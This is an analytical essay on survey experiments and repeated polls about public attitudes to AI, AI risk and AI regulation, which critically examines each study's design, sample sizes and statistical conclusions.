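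Even if opposing frames cancelled out perfectly in an experiment, that would not tell us much about a real debate, in which one side usually has more money, better-known speakers or more dramatic stories. People also normally choose what they read, whereas an experimenter can ensure that a sceptic of AI finishes a paragraph in its favour. Brodeur and colleagues also excluded the fastest respondents and anyone who could not name the study's two topics at the end, so their results describe the effect of a text on people who paid attention to it.

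None of these experiments measured whether the effects last. Participants answered in the same session, usually minutes after reading the text, and both Bingaman and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues leave that question to future research. Zaller and Feldman's theory gives a reason to expect some fading, because if a text works by bringing certain considerations to mind, its influence should weaken as others replace them. The effect of new facts might last longer, because a reader might remember the comparison with Ireland's electricity use the next time the subject comes up. Repeated exposure could also have a cumulative effect, which an experiment with a single reading can't detect.

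A delayed test needs a larger sample because small effects become harder to detect as they fade. If an effect shrank by half over a month, researchers would need about four times as many people to detect it, and would have to recruit even more at the start because some would not return.

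## Experiments on messages meant to raise support for AI rules

Campaigners for stricter AI rules want people to sign petitions, contact their representatives and think about AI when they vote, but most experiments on hopeful and alarming texts recorded only survey answers. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also let participants sign a real petition.

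### Political speeches and petitions in three countries

In the United States, Germany and Italy, leading politicians hardly mention AI in their Facebook posts or election programmes, although many voters expect it to destroy jobs. To find out why, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the three countries between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American presidential election.

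Everyone first answered questions about robots, AI and employment. The researchers randomly assigned 3,304 people to a control group, which went straight to questions about policy. The others read a short speech by a fictional politician. In the optimistic speech (2,773 people), the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic speech (2,650 people), the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech (2,691 people), the politician called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

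Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing. Everyone then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, and chose the measures they favoured from a list of nine. Finally, they could offer to sign one of three Change.org petitions, each with the same argument as one of the speeches.

In the control group, 64% wanted policymakers to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. The pessimistic petition attracted 17%, the balanced one 16% and the optimistic one 12%. Across all four groups, nearly 43% said they would sign, but only 320 people, or about 3%, did.

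Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The survey company did not allow a link to the petition next to the question, so the link appeared on the last screen, after several pages of other questions. Signing also meant leaving an anonymous survey to support something in public. The researchers added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that early signatories would not worry about being identified.

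Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same signing rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. A real campaign would probably collect far fewer, because most people are never paid to spend fifteen minutes thinking about AI and then sent a link to a petition.

### How the speeches changed opinions and willingness to sign

The table shows how each speech changed the answers compared with the control group, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

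| Outcome and speech | All | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants intervention: optimistic | −2.6* | −5.7* | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Wants intervention: balanced | +4.0* | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5* |
| Wants intervention: pessimistic | +6.7* | +6.3* | +2.7 | +10.8* |
| Would sign a petition: optimistic | −3.0* | −5.1* | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Would sign a petition: balanced | −3.5* | −5.1* | −2.2 | −3.0 |
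| Would sign a petition: pessimistic | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

The balanced speech made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to offer to sign anything. A campaign that tested the speech only by asking about policy would have judged it a success.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. This is too broad, because the pessimistic speech did not reduce willingness to sign. Its effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The gap between the pessimistic and balanced speeches is 4.3 points, about three times its standard error. So what the politician said about AI mattered, and raising the subject did not by itself make people less willing to sign.

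The control group had also just answered questions about AI and jobs, and about two-thirds of its members expected AI to reduce employment. Job losses were probably already on their minds. If so, a pessimistic speech would add little worry, while an optimistic or balanced one could reduce worry that might otherwise have led people to sign. People who had heard nothing about AI that day might react more strongly to the pessimistic speech.

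The fall in willingness to sign is statistically significant only in the United States. There, the optimistic speech mainly reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, while the balanced speech reduced it for both the pessimistic and the optimistic petitions. But the experiment can't establish whether Germans and Italians reacted differently from Americans. The effect of the optimistic speech was 3.7 points larger in the United States than in Germany, but the standard error of that difference is about 3 points.

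These effects concern what people said they would do. In their preregistration, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), Battiston and colleagues planned to try to match signatures to questionnaires by their timing, but they reported in the paper that they could not trace signatures back to the speeches. Better matching would not have helped much. If a speech reduced actual signing by the same proportion as stated willingness, the rate would fall from about 3% to 2.8%, a difference far too small to detect in groups of this size.

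The team had planned four groups of 2,900 people, but the groups that read a speech also lost more people than the control group and ended up smaller, partly because some people quit at the questions about the speech. Those who dropped out were more often young, poor or less educated. Battiston and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got slightly stronger results, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as patience.

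They also report that the effects are roughly twice as large among people who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions about the speech, and suggest that their main estimates may be too low. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the control group had no such questions. The filter therefore removed careless people only from the groups that read a speech.

### Why politicians might avoid the subject

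Battiston and colleagues use these results to explain why parties say so little about AI. They argue that populist parties look for issues that divide voters, whereas the speeches brought people closer to agreement. Among those willing to sign something, the balanced petition's share rose by 3.9 percentage points after the optimistic speech and 6.1 points after the balanced one. The balanced petition received 52% of the real signatures, compared with 36% for the pessimistic petition and 12% for the optimistic one.

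The researchers measure polarisation with a simple index:

polarisation = 4 × share of optimists × share of pessimists

The index is 1 when half the people are on each side and 0 when one side is empty. For the real signatures it is 4 × 0.12 × 0.36 = 0.17, about half the value for the opinions people expressed earlier in the survey. But this compares an opinion about the future with a choice of policy. Someone who is sure that AI will destroy jobs can still sign a petition to promote the technology and protect workers without becoming more moderate in that opinion.

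The researchers argue that mainstream parties have a different problem, because the speeches did not make people want more redistribution or regulation, the parties' usual remedies. This conflicts with the paper's own results, in which all three speeches somewhat raised support for both. Among people who passed an attention check, the speeches raised support for constraints on large technology companies by 2.4 to 4.8 points compared with the control group. Even the optimistic speech had this effect, perhaps because people who had thought about the subject for longer ticked more of the policies on the list.

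The last part of the explanation is more convincing. Nobody yet knows who will gain and who will lose from AI, so a party can't tell which voters to court. Many voters are just as unsure. Before reading a speech, 29% of participants gave no clear opinion on how AI would affect jobs, and the fall in willingness to sign came from this group. Some of them may never have meant to sign. They may have offered to out of politeness, without holding a real opinion, so that one short speech was enough to change their answer.

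The effects on policy views did not seem to last. About two months later, the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80). With about 750 people in each group, the follow-up could easily have missed an effect half the original size. It also came after the American election and the collapse of Germany's government, which gave people other political news to think about.

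All the speeches and petitions were about jobs and economic growth. A petition for mandatory testing of advanced AI might attract different people, and the experiment does not show how they would respond.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners who are mainly worried about catastrophe should talk about jobs and children instead. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

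The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the researchers could estimate its score fairly precisely.

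Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. The messages about children were the most consistent. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group. But in the detailed results, it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one low-scoring message could pull down the average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero.

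A ranking of messages doesn't show how many people each one would persuade. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 6% of readers to contact their representative and a message about extinction would persuade 5%. The jobs message would win most comparisons if most people found it slightly more compelling, and it might win just as often if the true figures were 6% and zero. The test had no control group and nobody signed or sent anything, so it measured which messages people thought would persuade them.

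In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs, the top theme, but rarely connected the risk to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs can therefore feel urgent and personal without leading people to ask for a new law.

Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to build a movement. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risks, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They hope, for example, that anger about harm to children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

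This aim gives them no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, since they say such warnings moved them to act. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a five-country poll in June 2025. A team that expects certain themes to do best may unintentionally write better messages for them. The test would be fairer if supporters of each theme wrote its messages.

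Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score of existential risk to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of personal experience to compare it with. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Other studies have found that people do respond to warnings of catastrophe. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophic risk made readers more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe.

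*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a larger shift at a Harvard book talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. The audience had chosen to attend, so it was unusually interested in the subject, and there was no comparison group. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people block out the subject. People can also believe a warning and do nothing about it, so these studies don't contradict the ranking.

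The ranking also predates September 2026, when public debate about extinction risk became widespread. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that economic worries raised the score for jobs and that world events raised the score for weapons. By the same reasoning, weeks of news coverage should make extinction risk seem less remote. But if fear of death is the main obstacle, more coverage may not help.

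Messages about jobs and children would probably still do best, because these topics affect people's daily lives. Existential risk is much less certain to stay last, especially since it did better among the youngest adults. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would settle the question cheaply and also give some evidence about which psychological explanation is right.

### Frames about power and justice

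The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on language, gives different advice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends presenting AI as an issue of social power and social justice. A campaigner might say that a few powerful companies control the data behind AI, or explain how arrest records can lead a policing system to send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods. The institute also recommends appealing to justice as a shared value, which it calls a value frame. Its later toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), tells campaigners to name who controls AI, who benefits and who bears the risks.

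The evidence predates the advice and comes from three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, described in the methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI*. The experiments ran between July 2022 and March 2023, and the first began before ChatGPT was released. The institute tested 32 texts against control groups that read nothing. Participants rated policies such as mandatory audits of training data and said how much a candidate's position on AI would matter to their vote.

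These questions could have shown whether the frames increased support for rules or the salience of AI, but the supplement reports results only for people's understanding of AI. For example, one text compared AI to an echo of society's biases and linked those biases to people in power. Its readers' agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than the control group's. The same metaphor without the reference to power raised agreement by only 1.75%.

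Each text had only about 225 readers. By the usual rule, a comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. In experiments by Bingaman and colleagues and by Brodeur and colleagues, opposing texts produced differences in policy views of about 0.2 standard deviations, so FrameWorks could easily have missed an effect of that size. With 32 texts, one or two would also pass the 5% threshold on any given question by chance.

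Support for the recommendations varies. The institute reports that the appeal to justice helped people in the survey experiments recognise harm from biased AI. For the power and social justice frames, it instead cites interviews with 100 people in two rounds and focus groups with 36. Some interviewees moved from blaming individual programmers to proposing stricter rules for the industry. Their responses are useful for writing messages, but people often say what they think an interviewer wants to hear, particularly just after reading a text that suggests the answer.

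The frames may also work against some kinds of safety policy. FrameWorks advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no consciousness. In focus groups and interviews, this definition seemed to reassure people who had feared that AI could take over society. FrameWorks considers that a benefit because it wants people to concentrate on bias and present-day harm. But a system doesn't have to be conscious to do serious damage. The definition could help a campaign against biased policing software but weaken one for limits on the most advanced systems.

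### Messages about an arms race with China

Another common argument against strict rules is that they would let China get ahead. Zhang and Dafoe tested messages on this subject in their 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups read a short news article:

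- The nationalist article called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior national security official.
- The arms-race article warned that competition could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if it lost some of its advantages as a result.

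Only the arms-race article had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, but did not significantly raise support for cooperation. The common-humanity article contained the same warning of war and changed neither answer noticeably. Perhaps Musk was the more persuasive source, or Hawking's appeal to humanity distracted readers from the danger. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested three articles on two statements.

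The nationalist article may have failed because everyone, including the control group, had already read in the introduction about billions of dollars going into a race with China. As in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the introduction may have produced some of the messages' intended effect in every group.

Many people saw no conflict between the two policies. Among those who favoured cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment, an overlap that a forced choice would have hidden. Zhang and Dafoe argue that campaigners need to explain the trade-off. They also report that readers of the arms-race article were more likely to see the policies as alternatives, but the evidence for this is weak. In GovAI's appendix, *Additional data analysis results*, the correlation between the two answers is −0.12 among those readers and −0.06 in the control group, and the difference is smaller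 than its standard error of about 0.07.

### Changing minds and prompting action

None of these experiments linked a particular message about AI to a real action. The best evidence on how opinion and action differ comes from petitions on other subjects. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who each talked to an AI chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot tried to persuade people in the main groups to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or animal welfare, and talked with the control group about something unrelated to politics.

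The researchers counted people as having signed the petition only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, they raised support for the petition's cause by only 0.15 standard deviations, so a modest average change in opinion can accompany a large change in behaviour.

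Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could go to the petition soon after the conversation, whereas Battiston and colleagues' participants had to wait until the end of a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a chatbot that could answer each person's objections. Either difference could help explain why so many more people acted in their study. The petitions also differed, so comparing signing rates directly would mean little.

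In the second experiment, the researchers tested eight strategies, and the ones that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. A chatbot that focused on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A chatbot that could combine all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Chatbots that helped people plan how to act, or led them from small commitments to larger ones, had the next largest effects on signing.

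Hackenburg and colleagues also report that effects on opinion and effects on signing were uncorrelated across versions of the chatbot. This is fairly weak evidence. The first experiment found a correlation of 0.05, but with only 15 versions, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. The poor result of the factual strategy is more informative because it came from a direct comparison between randomly assigned groups.

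Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Factual arguments can persuade someone who is undecided, but a supporter already agrees and may only need a prompt and an easy way to act.

This fits Converse's idea of an issue public, the minority who care enough about a subject to act on it. If AI has such a public, campaigners for safety policy face two separate tasks. They can enlarge the majority in a poll only by persuading unconvinced people, and facts may be the best way to do that. Ensuring that a petition gets signatures requires finding people who already want rules and asking them to sign while the subject is still on their minds.

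## Repeated polls and how the public mood has moved

Repeated polls can show how the public mood has moved only if the wording of the question stays the same. YouGov (2025) found in June that 43% of Americans were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that four months later, in a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The ten-point difference can't show whether opinion changed, because the first poll asked about concern and the second about likelihood.

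Most of the series that do keep the same wording are American, and few go back further than 2022.

### The jump in 2023 and the polls since

The steadiest series comes from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports how American adults feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited, and by summer 2023, 52% were. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and was 52% in June 2026.

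The margin of error for a single poll understates the uncertainty about a change, because both polls contain chance error:

margin for the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

The June 2026 poll had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the earlier polls were about as precise, chance is an unlikely explanation only for changes larger than √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The 14-point jump in 2023 is more than five times that threshold, and none of the later changes reaches it. Most of the jump came from the share who felt equally concerned and excited, which fell by ten points, while the share who were mainly excited fell by five.

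Pew Research Center also reported a figure of 37% for November 2021, which its articles often use as the starting point. The 2021 question first explained that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, so it doesn't belong in a series of identically worded questions. Leaving out the 2021 figure changes little, because the December 2022 figure is almost the same.

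Three other pollsters have repeated their own questions: Gallup, working with Bentley University; Quinnipiac University; and YouGov, a commercial firm whose respondents sign up to take surveys. The table lists their results below those of the series on concern and excitement. YouGov reports a margin of error of about 4 points. For Gallup and Quinnipiac, the last column is based on an assumed sample of at least 1,000 people in each poll.

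| Statement | Share of Americans who agreed | Changes larger than sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| I am more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) | Rise in 2023 |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | Fall and rebound |
| I am concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 43% (June 2025) | Fall and rebound, narrowly |
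| AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (Dec 2024), 47% (June 2025), 46% (Apr 2026) | Rise in early 2025 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sept 2026) | Rise to March 2026 |

The figures on concern that AI could end the human race come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (which reports the low point of 36%), and the June 2025 poll.

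After the shock of 2023, some measures of worry eased for a year or two and then climbed back. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes two years of improving attitudes that ended in 2026. The question on concern and excitement shows no such dip, perhaps because it offers only three answers. Someone who becomes a little less worried but is still more worried than excited gives the same answer as before. Gallup's question also has a middle option, which 52% chose in 2026, so people can stop choosing "more harm" without becoming optimists.

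Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good grew by 11 points in a year, while the share expecting more good fell by only four. The share giving no opinion fell by the other seven points, from 18% to 11%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people who were undecided in 2025 rather than from optimists who changed their minds.

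People have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. On a similar question about the next ten years, Gallup's figure rose from 73% to 79% in one year. Yet workers' fears for their own jobs have barely changed. In four YouGov polls between July 2023 and June 2025, 34% or 35% worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) got 36% with nearly the same question.

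Answers about people's own industry were much less steady. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% by April 2026. Only employed people answered, about half of each sample, but both changes exceed the roughly eight points needed to stand out from chance. Converse would have expected people to be surer about their own job than about the future of an industry, though a steady overall percentage doesn't prove that each worker's answer stayed the same.

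### Britain and the international series

The polling company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022 and now covers 32 countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release, and have changed little since. The timing matches the American jump, and because the two series use different questions and methods, together they are stronger evidence of a real shift than either is alone. Neither can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings and news coverage that followed it.

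In 2026, an average of 51% of people across the 32 countries said products and services using AI made them excited, and 50% said such products and services made them nervous. These are separate questions, so one person can agree with both, and Ipsos reports that many do. On the American question about concern and excitement, such people have to choose one or answer "equally".

The international average doesn't reliably show change over time because the list of countries has changed, as Stanford HAI (2026) points out in its AI Index. If 28 countries average 50% excited and Ipsos adds four where 75% are excited, the average rises to 53% even though nobody has changed their mind. Trends within one country avoid this problem.

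Britain is one of the more nervous countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons are nervous about AI and 29% are excited, with excitement down eight points since 2025. With 1,000 Britons in each survey, chance could account for a change of about four points, so the fall is probably real.

The British government has run its own tracker since 2021, now through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The fourth wave, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), covered more than 5,000 people. Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, quotes the DSIT report's conclusion that concerns dominated public perceptions even though awareness of AI was universal. People were split on whether AI would be good or bad for society. That wave came out in December 2024, too early to confirm the drop in excitement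 that Ipsos measured in 2026.

### Metaphors for AI, month by month

Polls with fixed answers record how worried people are, but not what they picture when they think of AI. In twelve of the sixteen months from May 2023 to August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a new group of about 1,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". Their paper, *From tools to thieves*, analysed 11,790 metaphors.

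A computer program grouped the metaphors by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 types. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

Cheng and colleagues then scored every metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". By this measure, "AI is a teacher" is more human-like than "AI is a calculator". For warmth and competence, they measured how close the metaphor's meaning was to words that earlier research had linked to each quality.

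Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine.

The percentages make the changes look larger than they may be. Warmth scores run from −1 to 1, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 would also be an increase of 40%. The trend in warmth is also uncertain, because it is based on a correlation of 0.62 between warmth and time over only twelve monthly averages, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.88. The evidence for human-likeness is firmer, with a correlation of 0.80.

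After giving a metaphor, participants rated their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to adopt. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. People who described AI in warm or competent terms trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. But someone who already trusts AI will probably choose a more favourable metaphor, and the researchers say their data can't establish cause and effect. Giving the metaphor first may also have influenced participants' ratings.

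Americans' concern about AI in daily life hardly changed, from 52% in summer 2023 to 51% in August 2024, while the metaphors people used for AI grew warmer. A worker can think of a chatbot as a helpful assistant and still worry about what such assistants will do to wages. The improvement Gallup found between 2023 and 2025 fits the warmer metaphors better. The participants in the metaphor study came from Prolific and matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but people who take paid online surveys may have warmed to chatbots sooner than others.

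### Before and after September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days a senior safety researcher at one of the leading companies publicly estimated a more than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. SmarterArticles describes coverage by CBS, the BBC and the *Guardian*, among others.

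The episode is a rough natural experiment on how much alarming news changes a country's public opinion. The news reached everybody at once, so there is no control group, and the test depends on questions that a pollster asked in the same words before and after.

Several polls measured opinion only after the warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans mostly wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the research group's new monthly tracker with Ipsos, which began only in October and so has no baseline from before the warnings.

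The best-sampled of the later polls comes from the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Between 24 and 28 September, they questioned 2,140 adults from a panel that recruits at random instead of letting people sign up. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so the 64% represents a clear majority. But Labow gives no earlier result for this question, so the share may have been just as high in August.

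Two pollsters do have matching questions. The first of them, Quinnipiac, asked again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected more harm, compared with 55% in March. If the September sample was about as large as March's, which had 1,397 people, the true change lies somewhere between a fall of six points and a rise of two. A large increase in pessimism is therefore unlikely. (The same poll asked about a threat to human survival, but gave no earlier figure for that question.)

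The result is less surprising than it sounds, because more than half of Americans already expected harm, and a warning about extinction within ten years has little to do with whether AI will improve people's working day. The baseline also dates from March, six months earlier, so a decline over the summer could have hidden a rise in September.

The other matching question, about priorities, shows a large change. Navigator, a polling project that gives progressive groups research and advice on messages, asks people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who included AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. It rose four points in the first eight months and ten in the next two. With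 1,000 people in each poll, a ten-point rise would be about six times its standard error.

The warnings probably contributed, but other things happened in the same weeks. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) mentions AI company leaders' calls for a slowdown and a midterm campaign in which data centres became an issue in major races. Navigator Research gives only the month of its September poll, which may have come before or after the resignation.

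Support for more regulation reached 66% in the October poll, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. With 1,000 people per poll, the true increase could be anywhere from two to ten points. The polls were ten months apart, so the increase can't be attributed to September. In April, 75% of YouGov's respondents wanted AI "much" or "somewhat" more regulated, but placing a different pollster's figure between Navigator's two would suggest a sharp rise and fall that probably never happened.

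The matching questions suggest that the September news made AI a more pressing issue without making many more people expect harm from it. This conclusion is tentative because it compares two pollsters with different baselines, but it fits a poll from earlier in the year. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran in late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Since many voters were already afraid, news could make AI a higher priority without frightening more people. Even in October, AI remained far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%) on Navigator's list.

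### How use and concern can rise together

Rapid growth in the use of AI has not reduced concern about it nationally. In Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, however, half an hour with ChatGPT made people less worried about AI and less keen on government limits.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The wording changed between the two surveys, but the rise is probably real because the earlier question asked whether people had *ever* used one, which should have counted more people. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that use also rose in Quinnipiac's data, with the share using AI for research going from 37% to more than half in the same year that expectations of harm rose by 11 points.

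The arithmetic is easier to follow if the national figure is split in two:

overall concern = share of users × concern among users + share of non-users × concern among non-users

Suppose 33% of people use chatbots and 40% of these users are concerned, compared with 58% of everyone else. Overall concern is then 52%. Now suppose another 16% of the population start using chatbots, perhaps because an employer requires it, and keep their old worries. Use has risen to 49% and concern among users has risen from 40% to about 46%, but overall concern is still 52% because nobody has changed their mind. Overall concern would fall only if the new users grew less worried, and would rise only if some people grew more worried.

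Regular users of AI are more positive about it than other people. In June 2025, YouGov found that 27% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. About a third of Americans were weekly users, so the figure for everyone else must have been about 56%. In Navigator Research's October poll, frequent users were more often hopeful than anxious (40% to 26%), while people who used AI rarely or never were far more often anxious than hopeful (58% to 11%).

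Frequent users feel very differently about AI from the sample as a whole, but their views on regulation are almost the same. Some 62% of them wanted more regulation, four points below the figure for the whole sample. So did 57% of people who said they love the technology. These comparisons can't show how using AI affects people's attitudes, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it.

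Regular users might want rules partly because people judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 46% expected AI to be bad for society, but only 28% expected it to be bad for their own lives. Someone can save an hour a day with a chatbot and still think that fake videos, lost jobs or the race between companies will leave the country worse off. They would gain nothing if they alone gave up the chatbot, so they can consistently keep using it and vote for regulation.

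Some fears are more common among people who use AI. An earlier YouGov poll found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were worried that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups worried about equally that nuclear weapons would end the human race, so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious. They may think AI is more powerful, or people who follow AI news may be more likely both to use it and to hear the warnings.

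### What a national average hides

The overall result in the main American series has stayed flat since 2023, but some age groups have moved sharply in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Pew Research Center stresses the rise and says little about the fall, though the two are nearly the same size. Chance would explain no more than about seven points of either change, even if each group made up only an eighth of the sample. Gallup also found that attitudes worsened fastest among young adults, with the share expecting more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

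Politics divides people in a similar way. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. An average of both groups would show a moderate national increase but not that nearly all of it came from liberals.

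Breaking the figures down by group helps, but the groups don't contain the same people each time. The 18-to-29 group covers twelve birth years, so in three years about a quarter of its members turn 30 and younger people replace them. Some of the rise in concern among the young may come from teenagers who were already wary when they reached 18. People can also move between political groups, and someone who has become worried about powerful technology companies may also have started to call themselves a liberal.

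Within any group, people can also change their minds in opposite directions, as Americans did in the 1980 survey about Russia. Concern in the main series rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. That could happen if just 2% of Americans became mainly concerned and nobody else switched. It could also happen if 98% switched, with 48% no longer mainly concerned and a different 50% newly so.

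## Panel studies that question the same people again

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether the government should limit AI, then asks the same people again a year later. Of these, 200 firmly support limits and 200 firmly oppose them. The other 600 have no view and are equally likely to answer yes or no each time.

In each round, about 500 people say yes, 200 who mean it and about 300 of the coin-tossers. A poll would report 50% both times. Everyone with a firm view repeats their answer, and about 300 coin-tossers repeat theirs by chance. So 70% give the same answer twice and 30% switch, but the overall result can stay the same because about as many coin-tossers switch to yes as to no.

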